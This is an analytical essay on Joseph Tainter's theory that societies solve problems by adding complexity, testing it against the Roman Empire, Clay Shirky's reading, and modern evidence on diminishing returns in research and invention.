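# Rising complexity as a way of solving problems, and whether societies can step back from technology they depend on

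## The claim and the words it uses

Joseph Tainter is an American anthropologist and historian who worked for nearly three decades at the United States Forest Service before moving to university posts in Arizona and Utah. He is known chiefly for *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (Tainter, 1988), in which he looked for a single explanation of why societies as different as the Western Roman Empire, the lowland Maya and the Chacoan settlements of the American Southwest collapsed within a few generations. He surveyed about eighteen cases, sorted the existing theories into eleven families (resource depletion, invasion, mismanagement and so on) and judged that none of them worked as a general explanation. His own explanation is economic. Societies solve problems by becoming more complex, but complexity takes resources to maintain, and further additions eventually bring less benefit than earlier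 ones did. A society in that position has little in reserve when the next crisis comes, and some of its members begin to think they would do better outside it.

Many readers have drawn a stronger conclusion from this, that a complex society can make itself simpler only by collapsing. If they are right, the conclusion applies to any technology that people build their institutions around. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what the words mean, and Tainter uses several ordinary words in a special sense.

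### Complexity and its cost

Tainter uses "complexity" to mean something closer to a count than to the everyday sense of being hard to understand. In 1988 he listed the size of a society, the number and distinctness of its parts, the variety of specialised roles in it, and the mechanisms that hold all these together. On figures he takes from Randall McGuire, a hunter-gatherer society has no more than a few dozen distinct social roles, while modern European censuses recognise 10,000 to 20,000 occupations alone. *Social complexity and sustainability* (Tainter 2006) defines complexity more briefly as differentiation in structure and behaviour, or the degree of organisation and constraint, or both, so rules count as well as parts. Complexity is a matter of degree, with no threshold at which it begins, and a band of foragers can gain or lose it just as an empire can.

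A hospital where nurses sometimes give patients the wrong drug might start by requiring a second signature. Later it might put a pharmacist on each ward, buy software that flags dangerous combinations, train everyone to use it, and set up a committee to review the warnings that doctors override. Each step would be a sensible answer to a real problem, and patients would probably be safer. The hospital would also have more roles, more rules and more information moving around, which is all Tainter means by complexity. He doesn't mean the word as a criticism. He thinks growing complexity has, on balance, made people in industrial countries better off, and he cites the longer and healthier lives of the past two centuries.

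Each such step has a cost, though, which Tainter defines as the energy, labour, money or time that people need to create, maintain and replace a system as it gains more parts, specialists, regulation and information. Maintenance and replacement matter most here, because the hospital pays for the ward pharmacist every year. Before fossil fuels, he notes, people mostly met the cost of complexity by working harder. The costs often fall on people who didn't make the decision. In one of his examples, software firms leave users and technical staff to bear the cost of supporting complicated products. In hierarchies generally, the benefits of complexity tend to go to people at the top, while people at the bottom bear costs that nobody with the power to stop it sees. In the hospital, the nurse who stays late to finish the forms bears such a cost.

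### Collapse and simplification

In his 1988 book, Tainter says a society has collapsed when it shows "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". "Established" means that the society had been at that level, or developing towards it, for more than one or two generations. He therefore leaves out the Carolingian Empire, which he regards as a failed attempt to build an empire. "Rapid" means within a few decades. He classes slower or less severe losses as "weakness and decline".

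Towards the end of the book, Tainter adds another condition, that collapse can happen only in a power vacuum, where no neighbour is strong enough to move in (*Excerpts from the Collapse of Complex Societies*, a published selection of passages from the book). He does not count the long declines of the Byzantine and Ottoman empires as collapses, because rivals took over what they gave up.

This definition does not require a disaster. Population tends to fall, and people trade less, specialise less and know less of the world beyond their district. But farmers who got little in return for their taxes may gain when the administration that taxed them disappears. Tainter calls collapse an "economizing process" for that reason.

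Simplification is the looser term. In the 2006 paper, Tainter defines collapse as "a rapid simplification", but he also uses "systematic simplification" for what Byzantine emperors did deliberately in the seventh century to save a shrunken state. The word is more useful with only the second meaning, so from here on it means a reduction of complexity that an institution chooses and survives. A hospital has simplified if it drops the second signature and the committee because software has made them redundant. Another hospital might end up with a similar staff list because it ran out of money and shut one ward after another as its nurses left, but that is something more like a small collapse.

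### Three claims that people run together

With the words fixed, the popular lesson breaks into three claims:

- Societies solve problems by adding complexity.
- Each addition tends to return less than the one before.
- A society that has gone far along this path cannot simplify without collapsing.

The problem-solving claim is that societies solve problems by adding complexity, the diminishing-returns claim is that the returns on added complexity fall, and the no-way-back claim is that societies cannot step back from that complexity. These claims are logically separate. Someone might accept the first and deny the second, or accept the first two and deny the third. If anything, falling returns are a reason to cut, because the less a department achieves, the less anyone loses by closing it. An argument from falling returns to no way back therefore needs a further premise about what makes cutting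 so hard.

Tainter argues for the problem-solving and diminishing-returns claims throughout his work. He says people accept complexity despite disliking its cost because it usually works, is quick to put in place, and builds on what they already have. His 1988 argument rests on four premises: societies are problem-solving organisations; they need energy to maintain themselves; more complexity costs more per head; and investment in complexity "often" reaches a point of declining marginal returns, where a marginal return is the extra benefit from one more unit of investment. The qualifier "often" is Tainter's own, and he says modern economic research is inconclusive on whether every complex society must reach that point. None of the premises concerns whether a society can undo what it has built.

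When he does take up that question, Tainter argues against the no-way-back claim. He reviews an older theory that he names the "Runaway Train" model, in which a society moves along a path of growing complexity and cannot turn, go back or stop until it hits something. He thinks the record does not support it. Late Aztec and Inca rulers had apparently seen that further conquest was no longer worthwhile, and had started to reform the institutions that drove it, when the Spanish arrived. In Hawaii, Kamehameha II overthrew the kapu system, an entrenched set of religious prohibitions. The Aztec and Inca cases are weak evidence, since nobody knows whether the reforms would have succeeded, and Tainter claims only that nobody can assume they had failed. More generally, he writes that "complex societies are not simply intractable fossils" and that when one does look incapable of change, that incapacity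 needs explaining.

The 2006 paper goes further and lists simplification among three historical outcomes: collapse, as in Western Rome; recovery through simplification, as in Byzantium; and ever-growing complexity sustained by new resources. Tainter sees the third in Europe since the Renaissance, which drew first on the produce of foreign lands and later on fossil and nuclear fuels. He adds that many businesses had recovered over the previous 25 years by trimming management and cutting costs. His accounts of Byzantium and these businesses are inconsistent with the claim that complex institutions never simplify except by collapsing.

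Tainter does support a softer version of the claim. He calls systematic simplification "truly rare" in the history of complex societies, and he thinks people turn to it only when they can no longer carry on as before. His seven strategies for coping with complexity include leaving some problems unsolved, finding subsidies, passing costs on to others or to the future, and making the costs visible to those who decide, but none of the seven is to dismantle existing complexity. He is gloomy about stepping back, but he does not rule it out.

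Tainter does say that societies are stuck in one case, when states compete with neighbours of similar strength. He argues that such states must keep their complexity up to their rivals' level "regardless of cost", because a state that drops to a lower level invites a neighbour to take it over. This argument would not hold for a society without rivals. It also counts against the possibility of collapse more clearly than against simplification. Tainter says the Eastern Roman Empire could not collapse as the Western one had because it had strong neighbours, yet the Eastern Empire is also his main example of deliberate simplification.

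### Where the flat version comes from

The no-way-back claim in its bare form owes much to an essay by Clay Shirky, an internet consultant and New York University professor. In *The Collapse of Complex Business Models*, Shirky (2010) describes a talk he gave to television executives, who wanted to know when online video would earn enough to cover their current costs. He thought this was the wrong question, because a company can also make a profit by cutting its expenses, which he believed many media companies were unable to do. He turned to Tainter to explain why. He summarizes Tainter's answer as saying that when societies fail to downsize in an orderly way, "it isn't because they don't want to, it's because they can't", and a little later writes, "Collapse is simply the last remaining method of simplification."

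EconLog (2010), an economics blog, quoted the essay's key paragraphs within days of its publication and applied them to the United States government. In a correction that appeared only in the comments, one reader recalled that Tainter's book mentions organisations, most of them private, that had successfully reduced their complexity.

Shirky supports his reading with a line from the book, that under declining marginal returns "collapse may be the most appropriate response". Tainter uses the line to make nearly the opposite point. He is arguing against "failure to adapt" theories, which hold that societies end because they cannot respond to changed circumstances. He replies that a society that collapses has responded, and in economic terms has responded well. Shirky's statement that societies collapse because they have become "too inflexible to respond" is close to the view Tainter is attacking.

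Shirky also wavers on whether such systems can be simplified. He writes that there is no way to make them a little simpler, but says in the same paragraph that even where moderate adjustments are possible, they meet resistance because they discomfit elites. Resistance to simplifying is different from being unable to simplify. About bureaucracies, he claims only that adding a new burden is easier than removing an old one. This claim about relative difficulty, often described as a ratchet, is much easier to believe.

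His evidence is a handful of stories. Engineers at AT&T could not see how anyone would sell web hosting for $20 a month, because it had not occurred to them to offer hosting that wasn't very good. A web comedy built on viewers' own anecdotes moved to the ABC network and had to drop them because of Writers Guild rules. *Wikibollocks* (Slee, 2010), a hostile and often funny reply, counters that Rupert Murdoch was expert at cutting production costs and curbing unions, and that the networks had used reality television to get Guild writers off their payrolls. Slee picks his examples too, but one success is enough to refute "can't", while any number of failures leaves open the possibility that someone could have succeeded.

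Another of Slee's objections is harder to dismiss. Shirky's example of cheap simplicity was a home video, shot in one take, of a baby biting his brother's finger, which had 174 million views. Slee points out that delivering those views took acres of servers, so the complexity had moved "to a different spot in the production chain". The same could be true of any reported simplification. If the hospital closes its pharmacy and buys the service from a contractor, its own staff list gets shorter, but the combined staff of the hospital and the contractor may not shrink at all.

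### The danger of a circular argument

If collapse is defined as rapid simplification, then the no-way-back claim, that no society simplifies rapidly without collapsing, is true by definition, and no fact about Rome, Byzantium or anywhere else could count against it. The rest of the definition rules out other counterexamples in advance, because a slow loss of complexity counts as decline and a small one doesn't count as significant.

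Tainter does not sort them that way in practice. The Byzantine state lost a great deal of complexity under severe pressure, and he still classes it as resilience. He must therefore be considering something besides speed and size, which seems to be who made the reduction and whether they survived it. That suggests judging each case from here on by whether the institution chose the reduction, controlled it, and survived it.

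"Chose" means that people with authority decided on the reduction, possibly under duress, since people rarely dismantle a working arrangement without pressure. "Controlled" means that their decisions determined what went and roughly in what order, rather than staff walking out or provinces breaking away. "Survived" means that the institution still existed afterwards and still did its main job. Each case then needs a measure of the reduction's speed and size, and an answer to Slee's question about where the complexity went. Cancelling a planned addition does not count, because it removes nothing that people already depended on. When the United States Congress stopped paying for the Superconducting Super Collider, an unfinished particle accelerator, it declined to solve a problem, as Tainter says, and no working institution had to learn to do without the machine.

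By this test, a single clear case of an institution stepping back from technology it depends on would disprove the claim that there is no way back. The more interesting questions are how often institutions manage this and what they sacrifice to do it.

One EconLog reader in 2010 thought of the tax code as an example of runaway complexity, then reflected that computers can handle an incredible amount of complexity. Suppose a hospital gives its drug checks to AI, then its rotas and triage, and the pharmacists who used to do the checks retire. Its managers keep the right to switch the system off, but they may no longer be able to run the hospital without it.

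## Why added complexity pays well at first and poorly later

Tainter's 1988 argument has four premises, which concern problem solving, energy, cost per head and declining marginal returns. Each premise faces a serious objection. Most of these objections have answers, but some of the answers weaken the premise.

### The premises and their objections

Archaeologists who hold a "conflict" theory of the state think governing institutions grew up to protect the wealth of a ruling class, in which case a tax office solves only the rulers' problems. Tainter replies that his argument, which treats complexity as a way of solving problems, works on this view too. Even an exploitative ruler has to keep people obedient, with free bread or with soldiers, and both cost money. This reply covers the costs of complexity but leaves open whose benefits count. A palace guard may be an excellent investment for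 the emperor even if the farmer who feeds it gets nothing in return, so an emperor who decides how many guards to hire may go on hiring long after the farmer would have stopped.

Tainter cites the anthropologist Leslie White, who estimated that a society running mainly on human muscle has about a twentieth of a horsepower per person, against hundreds or thousands in industrial societies. People can also learn to do more with the same energy. Tainter agrees that an invention can raise returns for a time, but he thinks agricultural societies produced too little surplus to support much research, and that improvements get harder to find once the basic invention exists. His argument is convincing for Rome, where farming supplied perhaps 90 percent of late imperial revenue and hauling a wagonload of wheat 480 kilometres by road doubled its price. It is more speculative for industrial societies,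 because it depends on future invention. *Sustainability of Complex Societies* (Tainter, 1995) includes further energy development as part of the solution.

The best objection to Tainter's premise that complexity raises the cost per head comes from one of his own cases. The Chacoans, who lived in what is now New Mexico from about 900 to 1200, traded food between high and low ground, where crops became available at different times of year. If each settlement had found its own trading partners and tracked their harvests, hundreds of them would have duplicated the same work. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, an anonymous reader's review of Tainter's book, quotes his explanation that a single administration did this with less work. So complexity can sometimes reduce the work a society has to do. Tainter could answer that the administration saved work only compared with running the same trade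 without it, and that settlements that hardly traded would have needed even less. The roofs of Chaco Canyon's great storehouses alone required 150,000 to 200,000 trees, brought from dozens of kilometres away. Even so, his description of rising cost per head as "an immutable fact of societal evolution" looks too strong.

The premise that returns decline is difficult to refute, which is a problem. Falling returns support it, and Tainter attributes rising returns to an invention or an energy subsidy, meaning a new source of energy or resources that supports complexity the society could not otherwise sustain. He draws a second curve for these cases, in which returns rise again, but argues that the relief is temporary. Conquest, the usual subsidy before fossil fuels, brings plunder once and garrison costs for centuries. But it could take a very long time to test whether returns eventually fall,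 so a lot depends on whether there is a good reason to expect them to fall at all.

### Cheap solutions run out and problems don't

Tainter argues that returns on complexity fall because people try the easiest solutions first. Suppose the hospital from the previous section could take ten measures against drug errors, and has a rough idea of how many errors each would prevent for the effort involved. It will start with the second signature, which takes a minute, and leave the review committee until last. Its returns will fall with every step because it adopted the most efficient measures first, even though nobody has made a mistake and none of the measures has got worse.

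Tainter finds that people in many fields use simple, inexpensive options before complex, expensive ones. Miners dig the accessible seams before the deep ones. Societies appoint part-time leaders before full-time ones, and general administrators before specialists. Gregor Mendel's work on heredity cost almost nothing, while the genetic engineering that builds on it is expensive.

The argument holds if the list of solutions is fixed and people know what is on it. Tainter admits that they often lack this information. The list can also grow. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer points out that in science an expensive discovery occasionally makes a new set of cheap ones possible. Such breakthroughs may be rarer in organisations than in laboratories, but the argument gives no reason to rule them out.

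Tainter thinks societies never run out of problems, which makes falling returns matter more. Droughts and hostile neighbours keep appearing. A band of foragers can scatter when food is short, but a dense farming population usually has nowhere to go and has to organise instead. Complexity also creates new problems. Tainter borrows an example from the economist Mancur Olson, in which a government issues tax rules, lobbyists look for loopholes, regulators close them, and both sides hire more specialists.

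People also come to expect the benefits they receive. Julius Caesar found 320,000 people receiving free grain in Rome and cut the number to 150,000, but it soon rose back to about 200,000. In the 270s, with the empire close to ruin, the emperor Aurelian replaced the flour with baked bread and added cut-price pork, salt and wine. By then the handouts did little more than prevent riots.

Some of what Tainter calls declining returns may be worsening circumstances. He imagines farmers who once fed themselves on about 2,000 calories a day, whose soil then deteriorates, and who need officials and irrigation works to get back to 2,000. He says the return has fallen because they now use more resources to eat the same amount. That is true compared with the past, but the irrigation was well worth building because they would otherwise have gone hungry. This matters for anyone who wants to return to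 the simpler system, because dismantling the irrigation would not restore the old soil.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a society's level of complexity, C, brings a yearly benefit of 20 times the square root of C and takes 2C a year to maintain, with both measured in the same arbitrary unit.

| Complexity (C) | Yearly benefit | Yearly cost | Net benefit | Extra benefit from one more unit (approx.) |
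|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 8 | 32 | 5 |
| 25 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 2 |
| 64 | 160 | 128 | 32 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 1 |

Each additional unit of complexity costs 2 and brings in about 10 divided by the square root of C. That return exceeds the cost until C reaches 25, where the net benefit peaks at 50. Returns diminish from the start in this example, but the society is right to keep adding complexity until the return on another unit no longer exceeds its cost.

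Beyond 25, each addition loses money, but the loss is easy to miss because total benefit is still rising and exceeds total cost up to 100. An official at 64 who asks whether the whole administration is worth its cost will correctly answer yes, and may then approve an expansion that makes everyone slightly worse off.

The Astral Codex Ten reviewer thinks the obvious question about Tainter's book is why a society would not just grow to 25 and stop, and that Tainter answers it badly. Tainter's answer is that new stresses keep requiring new organisation. The reviewer has a point, because new problems explain why complexity grows but not why it grows past the best level. If a more dangerous world raised the 20 in the formula to 24, the best level would move from 25 to 36, and a society that grew to 36 would be behaving sensibly. Tainter gives a better explanation in his 2006 paper, which is that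 complexity builds up in small steps, each reasonable and affordable when someone proposes it, while the damage accumulates and other people often bear the cost.

Tainter's own curve differs from the example, where total benefit always rises, if ever more slowly. He draws total benefit rising steeply, then more gently, then peaking and falling, so that a very complex society gets no more from its complexity than it did at some much lower level. He thinks benefit falls because the state taxes its farmers so heavily that they produce less. He leaves cost out of the drawing, so it shows where benefit peaks but not where the society should have stopped adding complexity, which would be somewhere before the peak.

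On either curve, a society that has added too much complexity has a good reason to go back. A society at C = 64 could return to 25, losing 60 a year in benefits but saving 78 in costs, for a net gain of 18 a year. On Tainter's curve the gain could be larger, because a society well past the peak could shed a great deal of complexity without losing any benefit. Diminishing returns can explain why a society at 64 is poor and vulnerable, but not why it stays there. A large one-off cost of moving back might explain that.

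In the 1988 book, Tainter comes closest to such a premise when he remarks that complex social features, "once developed", are "rarely dropped". He lists tax rates, standing armies and the pay of elites among the things that seldom shrink. The remark describes how rarely people cut these things but doesn't explain why. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer searched the book for reasons and found them scattered: people come to take state benefits for granted, and the contest between tax avoidance and enforcement only ever adds staff. On that basis, the reviewer separates complexity that a society can revoke, such as an unprofitable province or a research laboratory, from complexity that it can't, such as an administration whose services people have come to expect. Tainter does not draw that distinction, and the claim that there is no way back is weak without it.

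### How falling returns lead to collapse

Tainter describes two routes from falling returns to collapse. In the first, the society lacks the reserves to deal with a major crisis. Suppose a war costs 40 a year. At 25, the society has a net benefit of 50, so it can pay for the war and have 10 left. At 64, the net benefit is only 32, so the society falls 8 short each year and has to sell assets, borrow or raise taxes. Even if it wins the war, it is weaker when the next crisis comes.

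He concludes that collapse becomes "a mathematical likelihood", needing only enough time for an insurmountable calamity to occur. This is true of any society that faces some risk every year. A society with a 1 percent yearly chance of a fatal shock has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century. If falling reserves raise the yearly risk to 3 percent, that chance drops to about 5 percent. Declining returns bring collapse sooner, possibly much sooner, but the society was already at risk without them.

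The other route is that parts of the society gain by leaving, and in a sense return to a simpler life even though the state as a whole did not. In the table, a society at 64 has the same net benefit as one at 4. A district that could run its own affairs at 4 would on average lose nothing by breaking away, and if it had been getting less than its share it would gain. People can do this without rebelling, by hiding part of the harvest, putting themselves under a powerful landlord, or declining to fight for the government when an invader comes. The government then has to spend more on persuasion or force, with fewer taxpayers to fund it, which gives those who remain a stronger reason to leave.

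### The western Roman Empire

Conquest was very profitable for the Romans at first. In 167 BC they seized the treasury of the king of Macedonia and stopped taxing themselves. Annexing Pergamon in 130 BC doubled the state budget from 100 million to 200 million sesterces, and Pompey's conquest of Syria raised it to 340 million. Wealth from conquered peoples funded further conquests. But provinces needed governors and garrisons long after the plunder was gone, and by the time of Augustus (27 BC to AD 14) the remaining targets were mostly too poor to be worth taking, like Germany, or too strong, like Parthia. Expansion largely stopped, and the state had to rely on each year's harvest.

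That was enough for an ordinary year but not for a crisis. In AD 64, Nero had to pay for a war against Parthia and rebuild Rome after the Great Fire, so he reduced the silver in the denarius, the coin used to pay the army. Tainter's 2006 paper gives a drop from 98 to 93 percent silver, while the table in his book lists Nero's coins at about 92 percent. Debasement let an emperor spend now and leave the inflation to his successors, who debased the coinage in turn. By the reign of Septimius Severus (193 to 211), the average denarius was about 58 percent silver. A legionary's yearly pay rose from 225 denarii under Augustus to 750 by 235.

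Some emperors cut back. Hadrian gave up Trajan's new conquests in Mesopotamia and Assyria, which were too expensive to hold. Antoninus Pius tried to reduce the number of officials, sold imperial property, and left 675 million denarii in the treasury when he died in 161. These retreats were modest, and little yet depended on the provinces Hadrian abandoned, but they show that Roman governments could economise when they had some peace. Under the next emperor, Marcus Aurelius, a plague killed up to a third of the people in some areas, and wars with Germanic tribes used up the surplus, so he auctioned imperial valuables.

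From 235 to 284 the Roman Empire nearly broke up. By the count in Tainter's book, there were at least 27 recognised emperors in those fifty years and at least twice as many usurpers. Gaul, Britain and Spain had a separate government from 260 to 274. The silver content of one of the main silver coins fell below 5 percent, and the state eventually collected taxes in supplies or bullion because it would not accept its own money.

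Diocletian (284 to 305) and Constantine (306 to 337) rescued the empire by making its government and army larger and more complex. The army grew from just over 300,000 before the crisis to between 500,000 and 600,000. Diocletian split the provinces into smaller ones, shared power among four rulers, each with his own court, and may have doubled the bureaucracy. The state made sons follow their fathers into the army, the civil service and many trades, and Constantine tied tenant farmers to the land. Tainter stresses that all this spending went on keeping what the empire already had and brought in no new territory or wealth.

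Taxpayers could not afford it. Diocletian's land tax fell due whether or not anyone was farming the land, and the poll tax was still based on the original headcount after people had died or fled. Small owners owed about a third of their crop. After a bad harvest they borrowed or starved, and many ended up as tenants of landowners powerful enough to keep the tax collector away. In some provinces under Valens (364 to 378), between a third and a half of the arable land lay abandoned. Tainter thinks the total benefit of complexity began to fall at this point, because the state was using up the farms and people it lived on.

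In the west, losing provinces then reduced tax revenue, which left the government with fewer soldiers and led to the loss of more provinces. The Vandals took Carthage, which had supplied Rome with grain, in 439. In 444 Valentinian III introduced a sales tax of one twenty-fourth, around the time that he publicly admitted that landowners and merchants could not bear any more taxes. Some subjects had already changed sides, including Balkan miners who joined the Visigoths as a group in 378. By 476 the army in Italy consisted almost entirely of Germanic troops whom the government could not pay. They asked for land, the government refused, and they deposed the last western emperor, Romulus Augustulus.

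### What historians dispute

An essay from History & Policy (2006), a network of historians, challenges much of this account, most strongly with evidence about farming. From the 1970s, archaeologists walked large areas of the former empire collecting pottery brought up by modern ploughs. They could date much of it to within ten or twenty years, and used it to work out when people had occupied each settlement. Apart from small areas of northern Britain and north-eastern Gaul, they found more settlements in the fourth century than at any other time under Roman rule. Farm output therefore seems to have peaked under the governments that Tainter says were ruining the farms. Pottery can't show how heavily the state taxed those farmers or how poor each of them was, a limit acknowledged in the essay. Peasants may well have been overtaxed, as Tainter says, but a general decline in farming before the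 fifth century now looks unlikely. He relied mainly on written sources, which overrepresent abandoned fields because people wrote to the emperor about those more often.

The essay also plays down the inflation, which raised prices in silver coin but left the landowners' gold, purer silver and estates untouched. On this reading, debasement shows a government struggling to pay its army rather than a ruined economy, which still supports much of Tainter's argument. The larger bureaucracy may also have been less of a burden than it looks. Many of the new officials were local gentry who had run their town councils until the state confiscated the towns' funds, and then moved into imperial service. Some of the complexity had therefore only moved from the towns to the imperial government, as with the servers behind Slee's home video.

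The deeper disagreement is over what caused the collapse. History & Policy attributes it mainly to outsiders. A new Persian dynasty forced Rome to enlarge its army from the 230s onwards, which used up the slack in its finances. Then the Huns drove several large groups into the empire in two waves, in 376–80 and 405–8, too close together for Rome to deal with them one by one. Tainter would reply that shocks always come, and that an empire that had survived Hannibal should have survived these. He also claims that the invasions of the early fifth century were smaller than some that Rome had beaten in the late third. History & Policy says that Rome's neighbours had been growing richer and better organised for four centuries, partly through contact with Rome, and that by 440 they had formed two alliances larger than any earlier group beyond the frontier.

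In both accounts, the western state had no reserve left, but they differ over why. The dates give Tainter some support, because Nero was debasing the coinage and Marcus Aurelius was auctioning his valuables long before the new Persian dynasty appeared. Persia did not start the shortage, though it may have made it much worse.

The survival of the eastern half is harder for Tainter to explain, because it had the same institutions as the west and carried on for centuries. He points out that the western budget was only a third of the eastern one, and that the west had a northern frontier more than twice as long. In the worked example, this would mean that the east got more benefit from each unit of complexity, or needed fewer resources to sustain it. This reply is consistent with his theory, but it means that wealth and geography explain why only the west fell, while the complexity they had in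 common explains at most why both halves were at risk.

The idea that local people gained by leaving the empire also needs qualifying. According to Alice Friedemann's notes on Bryan Ward-Perkins's *The Fall of Rome*, the invaders took most of their territory by force or the threat of it. History & Policy adds that landowners couldn't take their land with them, so they had little choice but to come to terms with an invader who controlled their district. Many who left the empire were probably making the best of its failure to protect them. They may still have been better off afterwards. *Steve Muhlberger*, a post on the history blog Book and Sword, notes that fine pottery, stone houses and tiled roofs vanished north of the Alps in the fifth century, but that people buried in post-Roman Europe seem to have lived longer and eaten better than their ancestors under Rome. That fits Tainter's view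 of collapse as a way of economising.

Tainter acknowledges that he cannot test his explanation with numbers, because no ancient society that collapsed kept the records needed to calculate its marginal returns. He says he is asking only whether the framework helps to make sense of the case. It does, particularly with the empty treasury, but it does not justify his verdict that the western collapse was "in the end inevitable, as indeed it had always been".

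## How well the evidence supports diminishing returns

Tainter lacks ancient figures, so he tests diminishing returns on modern industries. Economists have since tested the idea on much more data, mostly about research, and two groups of modellers have turned his theory into equations. Nearly all of this evidence concerns single activities, such as dairying or drug development, that became more expensive to improve. Very little evidence addresses whether a whole society gets less from its complexity.

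### Milk, schooling and medicine

Between 1850 and 1910, American dairy farmers extended milking into the winter, fed their cows better and improved sanitation. In his 2006 paper, Tainter reports that the yearly yield per cow rose by 50 percent while output per unit of labour fell by 17.5 percent. These figures imply that farmers put about 82 percent more labour into each cow, and that the marginal return fell, with each extra hour producing about 61 percent as much milk as an hour had in 1850. The extra work may still have been worthwhile, because farmers give up little by working an extra hour in January if they don't have much else to do.

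The series also stops in 1910. During the twentieth century, farming productivity rose while the share of people working in farming fell. *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience* (Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues, 2024) takes this as a sign of growing complexity. Returns per hour of work therefore rose as farming became more complex. Tainter can reply that industrial agriculture consumes more energy than it produces, so returns per unit of energy fell. Both may be right, because the answer depends on whether one measures returns per hour of work or per unit of energy.

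How well the evidence supports diminishing returns also depends on whether one counts average or marginal returns, and Tainter does not always say which he means. He writes that in northern Greece, labour at about 200 hours per hectare is about 15 times as productive as labour at 2,000 hours. If he meant the average harvest per hour, a farmer who worked 2,000 hours would harvest a third less in total than one who worked 200. But Tainter says the farmer who works more harvests more, so the figure makes sense only if it describes what the last hours add.

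Tainter's clearest figures on marginal returns are for schooling. S. G. Strumilin, who studied education in the Soviet Union in 1924, found that each of the first two years raised a worker's skills by an average of 14.5 percent. The third year added 8 percent, and years four to six added 4 to 5 percent each. Tainter also calculates that in the late 1950s a year of college cost the United States nearly eleven times as much per student as a year of home education before school. This comparison shows that costs rise, but it doesn't measure what either year achieved.

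Tainter's most striking claim is that the productivity of the American health care system in improving life expectancy fell by nearly 60 percent between 1930 and 1982. He gets this figure by dividing life expectancy by health spending as a percentage of gross national product. This method is flawed, as an invented example with round numbers shows.

| Health spending (% of national product) | Life expectancy (years) | Tainter's index | Years gained per extra point of spending |
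|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 60 | 17.1 | – |
| 7 | 65 | 9.3 | 1.4 |
| 10.5 | 75 | 7.1 | 2.9 |

In this example the marginal return doubles, but the index still falls by 58 percent. The index is an average that attributes every year of life to health spending, as if people would die at birth without it. It falls whenever spending grows faster than lifespans in percentage terms. Americans would have had to live to 180 to keep the index at 17.1 while spending tripled. The index also leaves out medicine's benefits other than longer life, such as pain relief.

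Medicine may still have diminishing returns. Tainter notes that the basic research behind penicillin cost no more than $20,000, and probably few later drugs cost so little. Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, cites better evidence that the efficiency of pharmaceutical research fell by a factor of 100 between 1950 and 2010, halving about every nine years. This trend is known as Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). Some of the extra cost may have bought safer drugs, which a count of discoveries would not measure, but safety is unlikely to account for a hundredfold fall.

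### Patents per inventor

Tainter later worked on a larger test with Strumsky and Lobo. In *Complexity and the Productivity of Innovation* (2010), they used United States patent records to test whether invention has become less productive. In *The End of Invention?*, an article from Tainter's university, Gilbert reports that Tainter and his colleagues examined three million patents. In the mid-1970s, one person or a small group commonly applied for a patent. Since then, the average team has grown a great deal and the number of patents per inventor has dropped sharply. In a related chapter, *Productivity of Invention*, Lobo, Tainter and Strumsky conclude only that the usual optimism about innovation "may be unwarranted".

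That caution is sensible, because patents per inventor is an awkward measure. According to PatentWorld's *The collaborative turn and team size effects on quality*, a web page of patent statistics, the average American patent listed 1.7 inventors in 1976 and 3.2 in 2025. A researcher who divides the number of patents by the number of names on them will find that output per inventor fell by nearly half from this change alone. Yet three people who jointly produce three patents a year are as productive as three who work alone and produce one each. Counting each person once, however many patents they share, avoids this problem, but a patent on a new drug still counts the same as one on a bottle cap.

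Larger teams could be a burden of complexity if inventors need more specialists to get the same result, but they could also be producing better inventions. Patents per inventor can't show which is true without some measure of what the patents are worth.

### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and their co-authors avoided patents altogether. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), they compared the number of researchers in an industry with how quickly that industry improved. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay disputing their conclusion, reduces the method to one equation:

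productivity growth = research productivity × number of researchers

If growth stays the same while the number of researchers doubles, research productivity has halved. The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the doubling of the density of computer chips every two years. The paper estimates that keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen by about 94 percent.

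They found similar declines in other fields. A summary from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, *Big ideas are getting harder to find*, covers their work on corn, soybeans, wheat and cotton. Average yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, while research to improve them increased by a factor of 3 to more than 25, depending on the crop and the measure. Research productivity in agriculture fell by about 4 to 6 percent a year.

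These results depend on measuring progress in percentages. Going from a thousand transistors to two thousand counts the same as going from a billion to two billion, although the second step adds a million times as many. Measured by transistors added, chip researchers have become far more productive. The crop results still show diminishing returns when progress is measured in bushels. If yields grew at a steady percentage, the yearly gain in bushels was twice as large at the end of the period as at the start, while research had grown at least threefold. The gain per unit of research therefore fell by at least a third, and in the worst case by more than 90 percent.

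Even there, some of the research went into protecting crops and maintaining yields. If pests adapt, a breeder may have to work hard just to keep the harvest from shrinking, and that work will not appear as a gain in the yield figures. Tainter's hypothetical farmers on worsening soil were in the same position.

The most thorough reply so far is *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, by Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026). They accept the basic pattern, since they found in Census Bureau data that American firms' research spending tripled after 1977 while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat. But they object that Bloom and his co-authors observe growth, not ideas, and assume that ideas grow at the same rate, so if regulation or weak competition slows the economy, this method will count the slowdown as a failure of research.

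Fort and colleagues therefore measured the two links separately. They matched patents to the records of all private American employers from 1977 to 2021, and found that patents per dollar of research, adjusted for inflation, had risen. Among companies listed on the stock market, which most earlier studies relied on, the number had fallen, but even there citations and breakthrough patents per dollar had gone up. They then asked what happens when a particular firm spends more. In the late 1970s, doubling a firm's research budget went with about 20 percent more patents; by the 2010s it went with about 40 percent more. (These are conversions of their elasticities, 0.26 and 0.48.)

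Both numbers are well below 100 percent. A firm that doubled its budget got much less than double the patents in either period, which fits diminishing returns at any given moment. But the whole curve moved upwards over forty years. These figures show no sign of that rise ending, although Tainter would expect it to be temporary.

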